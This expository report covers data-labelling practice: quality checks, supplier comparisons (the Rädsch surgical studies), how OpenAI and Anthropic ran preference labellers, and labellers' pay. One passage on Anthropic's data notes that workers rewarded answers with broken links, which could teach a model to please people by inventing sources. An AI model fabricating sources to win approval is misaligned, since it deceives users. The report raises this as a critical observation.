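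These figures mean little unless the contract defines what counts as one label. Suppose a street photograph contains 20 objects, and each label has the same independent chance of being right. The share of photographs without a single error would then be much lower than the accuracy rate:

| Accuracy per object | Photographs with all 20 objects right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

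The contract also has to specify how far an outline can be from the edge of an object before it counts as wrong. Accuracy measures how well the labels follow the client's instructions, so a team can score 99% even if following those instructions produces labels that are useless for training the model.

Firms divide the checking between software and people. A script can find a missing box or an impossible category, leaving analysts to judge whether the box fits. Analysts also catch faults that a script would miss. One Indian annotator described a tool that moved boxes out of place shortly before it crashed, so analysts who knew about the problem watched for it. At Sama, many analysts were former annotators whose work had been especially accurate. They got a small pay rise, helped colleagues improve, and had their own checks reviewed by a supervisor. The Indian annotators who became analysts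 typically did so after about six months.

According to Tseng and colleagues, paying a firm per item may encourage it to work faster, while a flat rate tied to quality measures may encourage better labels. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two Indian labelling centres between June and August 2022 and found that clients had a disproportionate say in what the centres counted. The centres could easily report tasks, working time and errors, but not the judgement that annotators needed for difficult items. A firm that wants its staff to ask about unclear images therefore has to allow time for this, even though it may make the firm's figures look worse.

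### Returned batches and unclear cases

A client that audits a delivered batch by checking a small sample can easily misjudge it. Suppose a contract requires 95% accuracy, and the client checks 100 random labels and returns the batch if more than five are wrong. A batch that is 93% accurate would still pass about 29% of the time, while one that is 96% accurate would fail about 21% of the time. Checking 500 labels and allowing 25 errors would cut the chance of accepting the 93% batch to about 4%, but would take five times as long.

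Sometimes work is rejected because the instructions were at fault. An annotator in Wang and colleagues' study had labelled grass beside roads, and the client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel. The original instructions had not asked for this, and the two could be hard to tell apart in a photograph. The firm still had to rework the batch.

Passing unclear cases to the client early, as Sama's quality analysts did, can prevent this. In the Indian firms, team members often first posted such questions in a chat group with a screenshot, and the client was asked only if nobody on the team could settle them. This saves the client from answering the same question repeatedly, but a team can also settle on a wrong answer without the client knowing.

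Tseng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to the instructions. An update explains an existing rule or adds an example, so earlier labels remain valid. A modification changes the rule, so somebody has to find the labels made under the old version and correct or discard them. Separating dry grass from gravel was a modification. Because a modification adds time and cost, the guide recommends that everyone with a stake in the project approve it. It also recommends giving the team the change in writing, with the date it takes effect, so that the firm knows which labels to revisit.

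### OpenAI's small teams, 2019–2022

Some AI developers have run small labelling teams themselves, using many of the same methods. OpenAI described one of its early attempts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Its researchers obtained judgements from freelancers through Scale AI, which used gold questions to estimate each worker's reliability. When choosing the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, a worker and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Researchers on a follow-up project attributed this to a mismatch between the quality the researchers wanted and what the labellers were judging.

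That follow-up was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed their disagreements before writing the instructions. They then recruited more labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not continue.

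During the main work, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which helped expose ambiguous wording. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. Each comparison usually went to only one labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool that the researchers used to measure agreement. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements in a video call. OpenAI paid them by the hour and dismissed the weakest performers.

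On the comparisons for which the researchers had most data, labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. These rates are hard to compare with the 38% from the earlier project, because people in that project chose from more than two summaries.

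Discussion had a much larger effect, raising the researchers' agreement to about 95% on the comparisons they talked through. Some of the apparent error therefore came from disagreements that people could resolve by talking, although talking can also lead a group to adopt the view of its most confident member. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

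Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), needed people to judge a much wider range of answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They chose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, using four criteria:

1. Agreement with the researchers on whether a text was sensitive, meaning that it could provoke strong negative feelings.
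2. Agreement with the researchers when ranking several answers to the same request.
3. The quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
4. The topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because they could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third, but made the final choice by judgement. The selected labellers then received training, detailed instructions and access to a shared chat room. The researchers also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without a screening test. This group produced no training data, so its ratings could show whether people who hadn't helped train the model also liked its answers.

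The selected labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened group. OpenAI had screened mainly for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers, and a team chosen this way might well disagree more often. The unscreened group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, which suggests that this result did not depend on the tastes of the 40 people OpenAI had selected. However, both groups came from the same two suppliers, so they were far from a representative sample of the public.

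*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, used 56 contractors from Upwork and the labelling company Surge AI. The best-represented five supplied about half of the data. Agreement was similar to that in the other projects:

| Project | Labellers with researchers | Labellers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, training set | 73% | 72% |
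| *WebGPT* | 74% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, selected group | – | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened group | – | 77.3% |

These labellers were contractors, but OpenAI tested, trained and questioned them much as a managed firm would its staff. A client can therefore supervise labellers closely without employing them. However, the projects depended on researchers willing to do the labelling task themselves and spend time answering questions. This becomes harder as a team grows or the subject moves beyond the researchers' own knowledge.

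### Testing and reviewing experts

Recent projects often need people who know more than the client about medicine, law or finance. Candidates need qualifications to be considered, but the project still has to test whether they can apply its rules. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for testing AI, required at least three years of practical experience. Candidates then took an exam in their field and completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. A senior annotator reviewed the trial and could return it for revision or reject it. The project excluded experts who performed poorly or inconsistently.

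Some projects set precise pass marks. *D2VBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots handle everyday conflicts between values, required a master's degree or higher, 85 out of 100 in a closed-book exam, and close agreement with experts on 50 practice items. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

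The pass mark was about 0.75. If there were two equally common answers, chance agreement would be 50%, so a candidate would need to match the experts on 87.5% of items. With only 50 items, many borderline candidates would still pass or fail by luck. A larger problem is that people can reasonably disagree about values. A candidate may fail because they are careless, or because they weigh loyalty against honesty differently from the experts who wrote the answers.

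Other projects put more effort into training. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a test of whether AI answers include all the important facts. People who wrote its questions had to score 95% on tasks with known answers. Those who wrote the marking schemes watched a video, passed a quiz on the guidelines with at least 90%, and practised on examples. They then attended two 45-minute live sessions, and the researchers clarified the guidelines again in response to their questions. They could message the researchers throughout the project. Reviewers audited 10% of the completed marking schemes and returned them with comments for revision.

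A 10% audit can reveal a common misunderstanding but will miss most one-off errors. *ProfBench* (2025) had reviewers approve every stage instead. A supplier recruited and managed 38 professionals from eight countries, each with a PhD, an MBA or equivalent work experience. Each professional wrote a task from their own field, then a marking scheme of around 15 to 60 criteria, and then judged AI answers against it. They could not start the next stage until at least one experienced reviewer had approved the previous one, sometimes after several rounds of changes.

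Reviewers marked 41.4% of these professionals' criteria as needing improvement at some point. The project presents this as a sign of its high standards, but it could also mean that the instructions were unclear or that the reviewers were fussy about wording. Either way, a client that had accepted the first drafts because of the writers' qualifications would have received a very different marking scheme. The project also banned language models at every stage. A reviewer who sees several drafts and can ask the writer to defend a criterion is more likely to notice a breach than a marketplace client who sees only the final answer.

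## Which form produces better labels, and at what price?

In the most detailed comparison of managed firms and a marketplace, the firms' labels were both better and cheaper, even though recruiting, training and checking a team costs money. The comparison comes from two linked studies in which four labelling companies and Mechanical Turk workers traced surgical instruments in the same images.

### Five suppliers and three sets of instructions

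Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, took 234 still images from videos of keyhole bowel surgery. Annotators had to trace every surgical instrument and mark each one as a separate object. The researchers picked about half of the images by hand, mostly for difficulties such as blur, poor light or crossing instruments, and chose the rest at random. They wrote three versions of the labelling instructions:

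| Version | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Basic definitions and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 slides, 446 words | Adds counterexamples and rare cases, such as text displayed over the image |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | Adds marked-up pictures, including examples of wrong outlines |

Each supplier labelled every image four times with each version, making 14,040 labelled images. The companies assigned 156 of their own annotators, who labelled 72 images each, and 708 Mechanical Turk workers labelled four each. Nobody worked with more than one version. The marketplace workers needed a 98% approval rate and at least 5,000 approved tasks, which was much stricter than researchers usually required. The researchers answered no questions about the instructions, so that no supplier would know more than the others. They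 also tried to hide the experiment from the companies, which might have put in extra effort if they had known about it.

The researchers compared each outline with a reference outline, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the outline + area of the reference)

If the two outlines each cover 1,000 pixels and share 900 of them, the score is 1,800 / 2,000, or 0.9. A perfect match scores 1. A score of zero counts as a severe error and usually means the annotator missed an instrument or outlined something else.

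### Accuracy

With the minimal instructions, the companies had a median Dice score of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk's scores also varied more, with the middle half covering a range of 0.67, against 0.36 for the companies. The typical company made 307 severe errors, and Mechanical Turk made 549.

The researchers also used a statistical model to account for differences between images and between individual workers. In this model, a company annotator's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times a marketplace worker's, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.12. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of avoiding one, so if a marketplace worker had a 50% chance of making a severe error on an image, a company annotator would have about an 8% chance by this estimate.

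That gap is much wider than in the raw counts, where the typical company made 56% as many severe errors as the marketplace. The model compares individual workers on the same image, which tends to produce a more extreme ratio than the totals when workers vary a lot. The totals are more useful to a client buying a whole batch.

### Pictures and longer text

Adding text alone made no significant difference to severe errors or to the accuracy of the outlines. Adding pictures as well reduced severe errors at all five suppliers, by 13.6% to 52.3% compared with the extended text. The median reduction was 34.4% for the companies and 13.6% for Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk's median Dice score rose by 20%, to roughly 0.8, but was still below what the companies had achieved with the minimal instructions.

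The pictures mainly helped people recognise what to trace, and did not make them significantly better at tracing an instrument once they had found it. Under the rules, a metal clip or a bandage was not an instrument, but a trocar was. A trocar is a tube through which surgeons insert other instruments, and it is often transparent and easy to miss. A picture can show someone who has never seen one what to look for much faster than a paragraph can.

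The pictures probably account for most of the improvement, because the extended text had already covered the rare cases without any benefit. But the experiment did not completely isolate their effect. The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text, and it always came last, so a company might have learned from the earlier rounds.

Annotators would welcome more effort on instructions. In a survey of 298 annotators at five companies, Rädsch and colleagues found that poor instructions were the most common cause of problems at work, ahead of difficulty concentrating and poor-quality images.

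### The price of a usable image

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) added figures for spam, prices and QA. It covers 57,648 segmented images, in which somebody had traced the instruments, but its comparison of companies with the marketplace has the same 234 images, 708 marketplace workers and three versions of the instructions as the earlier study, so it appears to reuse the earlier labels. Mechanical Turk contributed 2,808 labelled images, or about 5% of the total. The others include the companies' reviewed versions and a further round in which the companies labelled 4,050 images. The two studies are therefore better treated as one comparison with a second analysis than as two independent results.

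An engineer checked every image in the comparison for spam, which the study defines as deliberately poor work submitted only to collect the fee. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk images were spam, and none of the companies' were.

The companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what Mechanical Turk cost for the same number of labelled images, even though their prices included QA. According to the paper's text, the median company was 61.1% cheaper, so it cost 38.9% as much as Mechanical Turk. A figure caption gives the same 61.1% in wording that could also mean the median company cost 61.1% as much. Both readings fit the range, but 38.9% is more likely to be right because the text is more explicit.

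A client needs to know the cost per usable label, which is the total cost divided by the number of labels it can use. If Mechanical Turk cost $100 for every 100 images and 20 of them were spam, each of the other 80 cost $1.25. On the same scale, the companies compare as follows:

| Supplier | Cost per image bought | Cost per non-spam image | Share of marketplace cost per non-spam image |
|---|---|---|---|
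| Mechanical Turk | $1.00 | $1.25 | 100% |
| Cheapest company | $0.245 | $0.245 | 20% |
| Median company, according to the text | $0.389 | $0.389 | 31% |
| Median company, on the other reading of the caption | $0.611 | $0.611 | 49% |
| Most expensive company | $0.815 | $0.815 | 65% |

These figures assume that the client paid for the spam. The client could have refused to pay, but only after finding the spam, and the figures leave out the cost of having an engineer look at every image. Even if the client had found all the spam for free and paid for none of it, any of the four companies would have been cheaper.

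Avoiding spam is also a low standard. Every company had more than twice Mechanical Turk's share of images without a severe error. If the client could use only those images, even the most expensive company would have cost less than 41% as much per usable image as Mechanical Turk.

Some of the price difference probably came from where people worked and how the researchers divided the job. The companies' annotators were in countries with low labour costs, while the researchers followed published advice on fair pay for the marketplace workers. Each marketplace worker also had to learn the rules for only four images. If reading the instructions takes six minutes and tracing an image takes two, four images take 3.5 minutes each, including the reading, while 72 take about 2.1. A client could have lowered the reading cost per image by giving each marketplace worker more images.

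Confidentiality agreements kept the companies' names and actual prices secret, so outsiders cannot check how typical the prices were. There was also a possible conflict of interest, because the lead researcher had worked for understand.ai, the company that provided the labels for the first study and paid for part of it. The comparison with Mechanical Turk should therefore be treated with some caution, although the second study's findings about QA were unfavourable to labelling companies.

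### Why clients expect firms to cost more

The common view that crowds are cheap may be right when the alternative is experts or in-house employees, but neither source cited here compares a marketplace with an outside labelling company that hires non-experts in a low-wage country. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists crowdsourcing as low-cost per item and expert labelling as high-cost. Teaching slides from the University of Sheffield (2019) cite a 2009 estimate that paid crowds could be 33% cheaper than in-house employees for tagging and classification.

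Experts are expensive whether a client hires them through a marketplace or a managed firm. Seven of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that limited resources, such as money and time, kept them from using experts regularly. If a client compares a firm's price for doctors with a marketplace's price for the general public, most of the difference reflects the doctors' medical training rather than the choice between firm and marketplace.

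Marketplaces also have an advantage on small orders. Toloka suggests that some managed services have a minimum spend of $5,000. If a usable image from a marketplace costs $2.50, the marketplace is cheaper than such a service for any order below 2,000 images, even if the service charges much less per image.

A low advertised price can also be misleading. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers and local students judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and the students $68.75, but the researchers had to disregard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. If each crowdworker had done the same amount of work, 100 usable labels from the crowd would have cost about $93. The crowd would have been cheaper only if at least 60% of its work had been usable, but only 44% of the workers met the standard. A client can use the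 same calculation to compare any two suppliers, although the students in this study were not a managed firm.

However, crowds can be much faster. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), people identified opinions about particular features of a product or service. Crowdworkers finished each study within two days, at about £0.41 for an example labelled by three people. Students, who received course credit, took several weeks. A client with a deadline might reasonably accept more waste to get labels that quickly, though for this kind of text it should also consider a language model. The paper estimates that this would cost up to $0.0025 per example with a model the client runs itself, and about $0.36 with an expensive commercial one.

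### How much does internal QA add?

The companies in the Rädsch studies all used QA on every image. Clients normally see only the corrected labels, but Rädsch and colleagues obtained the labels from both before and after QA through the software company that ran the project.

With the two fuller versions of the instructions, QA left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. It also left most severe errors in place. The table shows the share of severe errors before and after QA:

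| Company | Minimal text | Extended text | Extended text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

Better instructions reduced severe errors more than QA did. At all four companies, annotators whose instructions included pictures made fewer severe errors before QA than were left after QA when annotators had only the minimal text. Improving instructions is also cheaper, because the client writes them once, while a QA worker has to look at every image.

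Rädsch and colleagues conclude that QA brings "only marginal improvements, if any". That is a little harsh, because with the extended text, QA removed about a third of the severe errors at Companies 2 and 3. The median doesn't show this improvement because the typical outline was already very good and QA helped mainly with the worst ones. For example, on a score of how closely the edges of the outlines matched, QA raised the 25th percentile at Company 2 from 0.66 to 0.92. A client testing surgical software might care a great deal about the worst images.

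At Company 2, QA made the labels worse when annotators and QA workers both had only the minimal text instructions. A reviewer who misunderstood the instructions could have changed correct outlines into wrong ones. A reviewer who shares an annotator's misunderstanding will also approve the mistake, just as a majority of marketplace workers can agree on a wrong answer.

Some reviewers may also have let errors pass because fixing them took effort. Beck (2025), in *Improving annotation quality*, found that people checking pre-filled labels were less likely to correct one if they had to supply the right value themselves. QA workers may be similarly reluctant, because they have to redraw any poor outline they spot.

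The number of corrections is a poor guide to the quality of the work. Company 1 changed about one image in three and Company 4 about one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better labels with both fuller versions of the instructions. More expensive companies did not have more effective QA.

QA was more likely to improve an image's labels if the instruments were underexposed, crossed each other or were partly hidden. Blood and reflections made no significant difference, although smoke over an instrument did. A client could therefore request QA for the images most likely to benefit and spend the rest of the QA budget on the labelling instructions.

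The study doesn't prove that firms could drop QA without harm. The annotators knew that somebody would check their work, which may have made them more careful. The study also measured only the corrections to a single job, so it would have missed any gradual improvement from showing annotators their mistakes every morning.

Checks can also help the client improve the instructions. Meta's researchers did this for their image model, *SAM 3*. They reviewed the work of the supplier's annotators and its QA team, met the supplier every week, answered questions about unclear cases in a shared spreadsheet, and kept adding those cases to the guidelines. They report that this reduced repeated errors, though they give no figures. Rädsch and colleagues refused to answer questions, so their results may understate what a firm can achieve with the client's help.

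### Does the form of organisation explain the gap?

The Rädsch results are useful to a client choosing between similar suppliers for similar work, because finding good annotators is part of the service a firm sells. They are weaker evidence that the form of organisation caused the difference, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to a company or a marketplace, so the two groups differed in many other ways.

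Company annotators mostly labelled full-time and relied on it as their main income, while Mechanical Turk workers spent fewer hours on it each week. The company annotators also had 72 images to practise on, while the Mechanical Turk workers had four. A worker who learns how to label a transparent trocar on the fourth and last image cannot apply that knowledge to another one.

The two groups also used different drawing tools, which could have affected the results even though nobody had used their tool before and the researchers tested both. In *Task Configuration Impacts Annotation Quality and Model Training Performance*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2025) found that crowdworkers produced significantly better outlines with a paintbrush than with tools for drawing polygons or dragging curves. Paying them per object instead of per image also helped. A marketplace client that chooses the wrong tool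 or payment method could get poor labels from capable people.

Bauchwitz and Cummings also found that many labelling errors made the trained models worse, but models could tolerate error patterns common in crowdsourced work. A gap in Dice scores between two sets of labels may therefore overstate the difference between the models trained on them. The gap matters more for test data, where a wrong label can lower a good model's score.

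The researchers also set strict entry filters for marketplace workers but left out many of the usual defences, such as a qualification test or combining several people's outlines. Buying three outlines per image and combining them by majority would have removed most of the spam, but it would have cost between 3.7 and 12 times as much as buying one outline from a company, making the marketplace even less competitive on price.

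The choice of suppliers and task also limits the conclusions. The researchers picked companies with good records on large projects and checked their working conditions, so a client that hired the cheapest firm could do worse. They tested only one marketplace, which has since closed, and a site that checks its workers' identities might have had much less spam. The task depended unusually heavily on learning unfamiliar rules, so the gap could be smaller for a task most people already understand, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a dog.

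The difference in spam is the result most likely to come from the form of organisation. A marketplace worker could submit nonsense, collect the fee and move on to another client, whereas a company annotator who did the same would have to answer to a team lead. A different drawing tool is unlikely to explain why one in five submissions was spam. It is less clear how much of the difference in accuracy came from supervision and how much from practice, tools and working hours.

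### Medical crowds that matched experts

Rädsch and colleagues cite two other studies in which specialised medical crowds performed about as well as experts. Duggan and colleagues (2023) studied the labelling of lung ultrasound, and Kentley and colleagues (2023) studied the labelling of features visible in magnified images of skin. Both used a game-like format. Kentley and colleagues describe their crowd as untrained, so the participants did not need medical qualifications to do well.

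This is consistent with the surgical results, because the two surgical studies compared a specialised crowd with experts, while Rädsch and colleagues compared a general marketplace with companies whose annotators were not doctors. Together, the findings suggest that designing the task and explaining it well can matter more than whether the workers are employees. Rädsch and colleagues also say in their first study that medical knowledge may often be needed only to write the instructions.

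General crowds can also fail badly at medical work. Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), whom Rädsch and colleagues also cite, asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark airways in chest scans and found up to 67.8% of the results unusable. At that rate, a usable label costs about three times the advertised price.

### Preference data

Suppliers of preference data are harder to compare because the client has no reference answer to measure them against. The client can work out the price per comparison without knowing how many of the comparisons were right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%, and that the link between their quality and the trained model's performance is unclear.

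In two projects from 2022, OpenAI trained a screened team for InstructGPT, while the AI company Anthropic supervised its workers lightly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification to chat with its models. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

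Anthropic's researchers checked samples of workers' writing because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge answers well. They did not screen workers by how often their judgements matched the researchers' own. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked one. When the researchers assessed the workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept a list of preferred workers, invited them to a chat channel and adjusted pay when they reported that a task was slow. They also hired people through Upwork, where paying by the hour was easier. Although Anthropic found most of these workers on a marketplace, much of the data came from what was in effect a small team with little formal training.

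The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's projects. OpenAI's selected labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. There are several problems with attributing this difference of nearly ten percentage points to better management.

Anthropic's figure measures agreement between workers and researchers, while OpenAI's measures agreement among workers. These can differ, for example when workers share a preference for long answers that the researchers dislike. OpenAI also selected workers partly for their agreement with its researchers, which Anthropic deliberately did not do.

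The material also differed. When two answers are almost equally good, even careful people will agree only about half the time. Suppose two people agree on 90% of pairs with a clear winner and 50% of close pairs. They would agree 63% of the time overall if about a third of the pairs had a clear winner, and 73% if 57% did, so the same two people could produce both companies' results.

The wording of the question can also change the agreement rate. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. That increase of five to seven points is more than half the gap between Anthropic's figure and OpenAI's.

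Developers do not always want high agreement either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers who apply the developer's own judgement to new cases from those who provide evidence of what a wider population thinks. A 63% agreement rate with the developer's researchers is a serious weakness in the first case, but in the second the disagreement may be the information the developer is paying for.

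Anthropic's data had at least one clear fault. Workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, although Anthropic had told them to reward honesty. The researchers had not expected the workers to check facts thoroughly. A managed firm could have required annotators to open every link, but the client would have had to pay for the extra time. Without that check, the data could teach a model to please people by inventing sources.

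Both projects still produced useful models. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this. OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the two labelling methods, because the models, the competing answers and the judges all differed.

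OpenAI tested how much it matters which people supply the preferences, though only within its own team of labellers. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. A similar experiment could compare a marketplace with a managed firm. Workers from each would judge the same pairs of answers, the developer would train a model on each set of choices, and a separate group of people would say which model they preferred.

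## What do workers earn, and how secure is the income?

The price a client pays is a poor guide to what the worker earns, because the supplier keeps part of it and much of the worker's time may be unpaid. Effective hourly pay is total earnings divided by all hours worked, paid and unpaid. If a job pays $20 an hour and a worker does 30 paid hours plus 10 hours of unpaid tests and training, the worker earns $600 for 40 hours, or an effective $15 an hour.

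AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation that drew on more than 50 interviews, describes a man in Brighton who joined Outlier, a contractor network owned by Scale AI, in December 2024. His rate was $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour, below the minimum. Another 36 paid hours without more training would have raised the figure to $12.86. Workers on short projects therefore earn less than the hourly rate suggests when each new project brings more unpaid training.

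### About $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk

The best records of unpaid time come from Mechanical Turk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser extension that workers chose to install and that logged when they accepted each task and when they submitted it or gave it up. The data covers 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017.

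Working time was hard to define even with these logs. Workers often accepted several tasks at once so that nobody else could take them, and adding up the time for each task counts some minutes twice. Hara and colleagues therefore calculated hourly pay in three ways:

| How they counted working time | Median worker | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every task from acceptance to the end, including overlaps | $1.77 | $3.13 |
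| The same, with overlapping time counted once | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Overlaps counted once, plus gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 | $3.32 |

The median wage is close to $2 an hour by any of these methods. By the first method, only 4.2% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

Tasks that workers gave up before submitting were the largest source of unpaid time. They made up 12.8% of tasks but 45,778 of the 143,981 hours counted by the first method. The logs do not record why workers gave up, but broken pages or confusing instructions could be reasons. The 45,778 hours probably overstate the work lost. Half of these tasks took less than 28 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, which suggests that workers left some of them open while doing something else. Counting overlapping time only once also reduces the total for all tasks to 98,427 hours.

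The figures for time spent searching for tasks are too low. They include about 4,600 hours of short gaps between tasks but leave out longer searches, such as those lasting five minutes. Rejected work accounted for only 0.7% of the hours spent on tasks with a known outcome. Rejections mattered to workers mainly because they lowered their approval rate.

Many clients paid well above these medians. The average client paid $11.58 an hour for submitted work, but low-paying clients posted far more of it, and one client alone posted more than 400,000 of the tasks in the data. Pay also varied by type of work, with a median of $1.24 an hour for transcribing data and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Tasks that required a minimum number of earlier approvals paid $4.14, compared with $2.45 for tasks with no entry requirements, so newcomers could not take some of the better-paid work.

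The workers in this study may not have been typical, since they had installed a tool for finding well-paid tasks. Half of them also recorded about six hours of work or less. But a median of $2 an hour is so far below the minimum wage that a moderately unusual sample would not change the conclusion that typical pay falls short of it.

### Why low-paying clients kept their workers

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that few workers left the worst-paying clients, even with thousands of clients on one site. They estimated that the elasticity of labour supply (the percentage change in the number of willing workers divided by the percentage change in pay) was about 0.1, so a client that cut its pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its workers.

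The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they collected about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and checked whether better-paid batches filled faster. Clients may pay more for unpleasant tasks, which would hide the effect of pay, so they used machine learning to adjust for each batch's description, size, time limit and other features. Second, they reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random.

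In one of these experiments, three groups of 600 workers received offers to sort product reviews into positive and negative. At 3 cents a review, 357 accepted; at 4 cents, 351; and at 5 cents, 371. Raising the pay by two-thirds attracted 14 more people. In another experiment, where the task was to think of creative uses for a brick, 68 of 131 people accepted for no pay and 82 of 118 accepted for 25 cents. These people had earlier asked to hear about future tasks, so they were probably keener than most.

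A standard model shows what this means for bargaining power. If a task is worth p to the client and the elasticity is η, the most profitable wage is

w = p × η / (1 + η)

With an elasticity of 0.1, the client would pay 9% of what the work is worth to it. Dube and colleagues' fuller model, which also includes workers' decisions to continue after a first task, gives less than 20%. Both figures show how low pay could go if clients used all the power they had, but neither measures what clients gained from the work.

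Dube and colleagues suggest that clients' power over pay came from how the market worked. Clients set the price and workers could not negotiate. Workers also differed in which tasks they liked, and the site did not let them sort tasks by real hourly pay, so better offers were hard to find. Clients gained little by paying more, since higher pay attracted few extra workers.

These results apply to very small sums. A person who ignores a difference of one or two cents might still resign over a 10% cut in salary, so the estimate should not be applied to managed firms or to contractors earning $100 an hour.

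### OpenAI's contract with Sama

Managed firms set pay differently, because the client pays the firm and the firm pays its staff. The best-known figures come from Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya, where staff labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less toxic. According to TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* cites TIME's figure of $12.50 an hour for what OpenAI paid Sama, which is six to nine times what the workers took home.

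The firm had to pay for managers, quality analysts, offices and taxes out of the difference, so it was not all profit. But the difference shows that a client can pay a firm well above the US minimum wage without the labeller receiving much of the money.

According to BigDATAwire, Sama replied that it paid the equivalent of $210 to $323 a month, which it described as more than double Kenya's minimum wage. For someone working 180 hours a month, that would be $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, so Sama and TIME roughly agreed about the amount. They disagreed about whether to judge the pay by Kenyan wages or by what OpenAI was paying.

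### Managed firms in 2025 and 2026

Most managed firms operate in countries with lower wages. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) mapped 116 outsourcing firms that do data work and found that 80% placed all their labour in the Global South. Of the firms that listed their locations, 46% had workers in India, 19% in the Philippines and 10% in the United States.

Silva collects recent complaints from workers in both richer and poorer countries. Kenyan data workers described very low wages and little job security in 2024. In the Philippines, people labelling data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI reported in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or paid leave. In January 2026, Dublin staff at Covalen, which does AI training work for Meta, went on strike for union recognition, better wages and better redundancy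 terms. These reports do not show how common such conditions are. The Philippine case is also weak evidence about managed firms, because Scale AI generally treats its labellers as independent contractors.

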